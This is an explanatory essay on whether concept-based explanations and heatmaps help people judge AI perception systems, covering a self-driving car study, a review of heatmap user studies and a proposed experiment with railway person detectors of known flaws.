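*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives an example from the tests. Tomov is a senior author of the study and works for Motional, which supplied the car. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

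In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the explanation showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist and that a separate emergency system had braked. The safety driver then became more cautious around the cyclist. Accounts of the underlying fault differ. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner did not use the detection in its decisions. An accident investigator would need to know which account is right, and the concept display alone may not provide enough information to tell.

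In larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations also significantly improved people's predictions of how the car would behave. Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%.

These results fit those of *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps. Some heatmaps improved people's performance, but many had no effect or made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding a bias, than when people had to judge the image itself. The CRP and CW-Net studies both set tasks about the AI. However, in such tasks the heatmaps usually helped only when the AI's prediction was wrong. If the same is true of concept explanations, they will help least with correct decisions made for a bad reason.

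### Why the results differ

Achtibat and colleagues asked about one named feature, and the CW-Net study asked people to predict what a car would do. Those questions have correct answers, but Müller and Klausing asked participants to rate how well an AI had done its job, which has no correct answer. A participant could realise that the AI had used the background but still give it a high score because its decision was right. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who failed to notice the repeated background from people who noticed it and didn't mind. Asking "Would this AI work equally well at another station?" would help to distinguish them. Müller's own review recommends measuring performance instead of subjective impressions, because the two can diverge.

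The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) sets a more direct task. Participants read that a classifier may learn to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and then mark the concepts that a classifier should not be using. This tests whether people can find a bias when they are looking for one. A safety assessor's task lies between this and Müller's experiments, because the assessor knows that biases are common but not which ones a particular detector has.

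The explanations also differed in how much the reader had to work out. A black border is a single feature in a fixed place, and CW-Net names its concepts in words. A railway scene combines a person, a distance, a direction, an action and a background, so the reader has to notice what stays the same across five pictures. Real explanations could be harder still because, as Müller and Klausing point out, a real set might show a different place in every picture, but only rural areas or only sunny weather.

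None of Müller's participants were trained assessors, and expertise could change the results in either direction. Müller expects that AI specialists might pay more attention to what a detector can do, while railway specialists might focus even more on danger. *Beyond object identification* (2025) analysed how train drivers judge collision risk and found that they rely heavily on context and consider what people are doing and thinking. A driver might therefore see nothing wrong with an AI that uses the background, because the surroundings of a real railway line often help to predict danger.

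The AI was also simulated, so the experiments can't show how often people would misread a real detector's explanations. Concept-based explanations for judgements as abstract as "dangerous" did not yet exist when Müller ran the 2025 study. The task would probably be harder with a real detector, since its reference images would be less tidy than hand-picked ones.

### What a study with real assessors would have to measure

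Such a study needs detectors whose flaws the researchers already know. They could train several versions of a person detector, some of which rely on a feature of the surroundings, such as the platform edge. Editing that feature out of test images would confirm which versions depend on it. The platform edge should appear as often in the reference images for some of the sound versions as it does for the flawed ones, so that assessors can't succeed by rejecting every detector with a repeated background.

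The researchers would then randomly divide the assessors into three groups. One group would get only the test results, another would also get heatmaps, and the third would get the test results with concept rankings and reference images. The first group is needed as a baseline to tell whether the explanations helped.

Each assessor would decide whether the evidence supports the claim that the detector recognises people by their bodies. Assessors would also name any feature that worries them, choose the next tests to run, and predict how well the detector would work at a new station. The researchers can score these answers against the known flaws. They should report how many flawed detectors the assessors rejected and how many sound ones they accepted, along with the assessors' confidence and the time they took.

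The images should include people the detector missed. The explanation for a missed person depends on which candidate box the researchers choose. Ratings also depend on the form of the questions. In Müller's detection experiment, sequences with obvious misses scored 53.9 when participants rated the whole sequence, but 69.0 when they rated each image and Müller averaged the results. The researchers should therefore fix the procedure in advance and ask separately whether the AI detected the person and how dangerous the situation was.

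Finding enough assessors would be difficult. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 75%. If each assessor judges one detector, the study needs about 58 people in each of its three groups, or 174 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The study would need fewer people if each judged several detectors, but the researchers would have to withhold the correct answers until the end, because an assessor who learns that one detector relied on the platform edge will look for it in the next.
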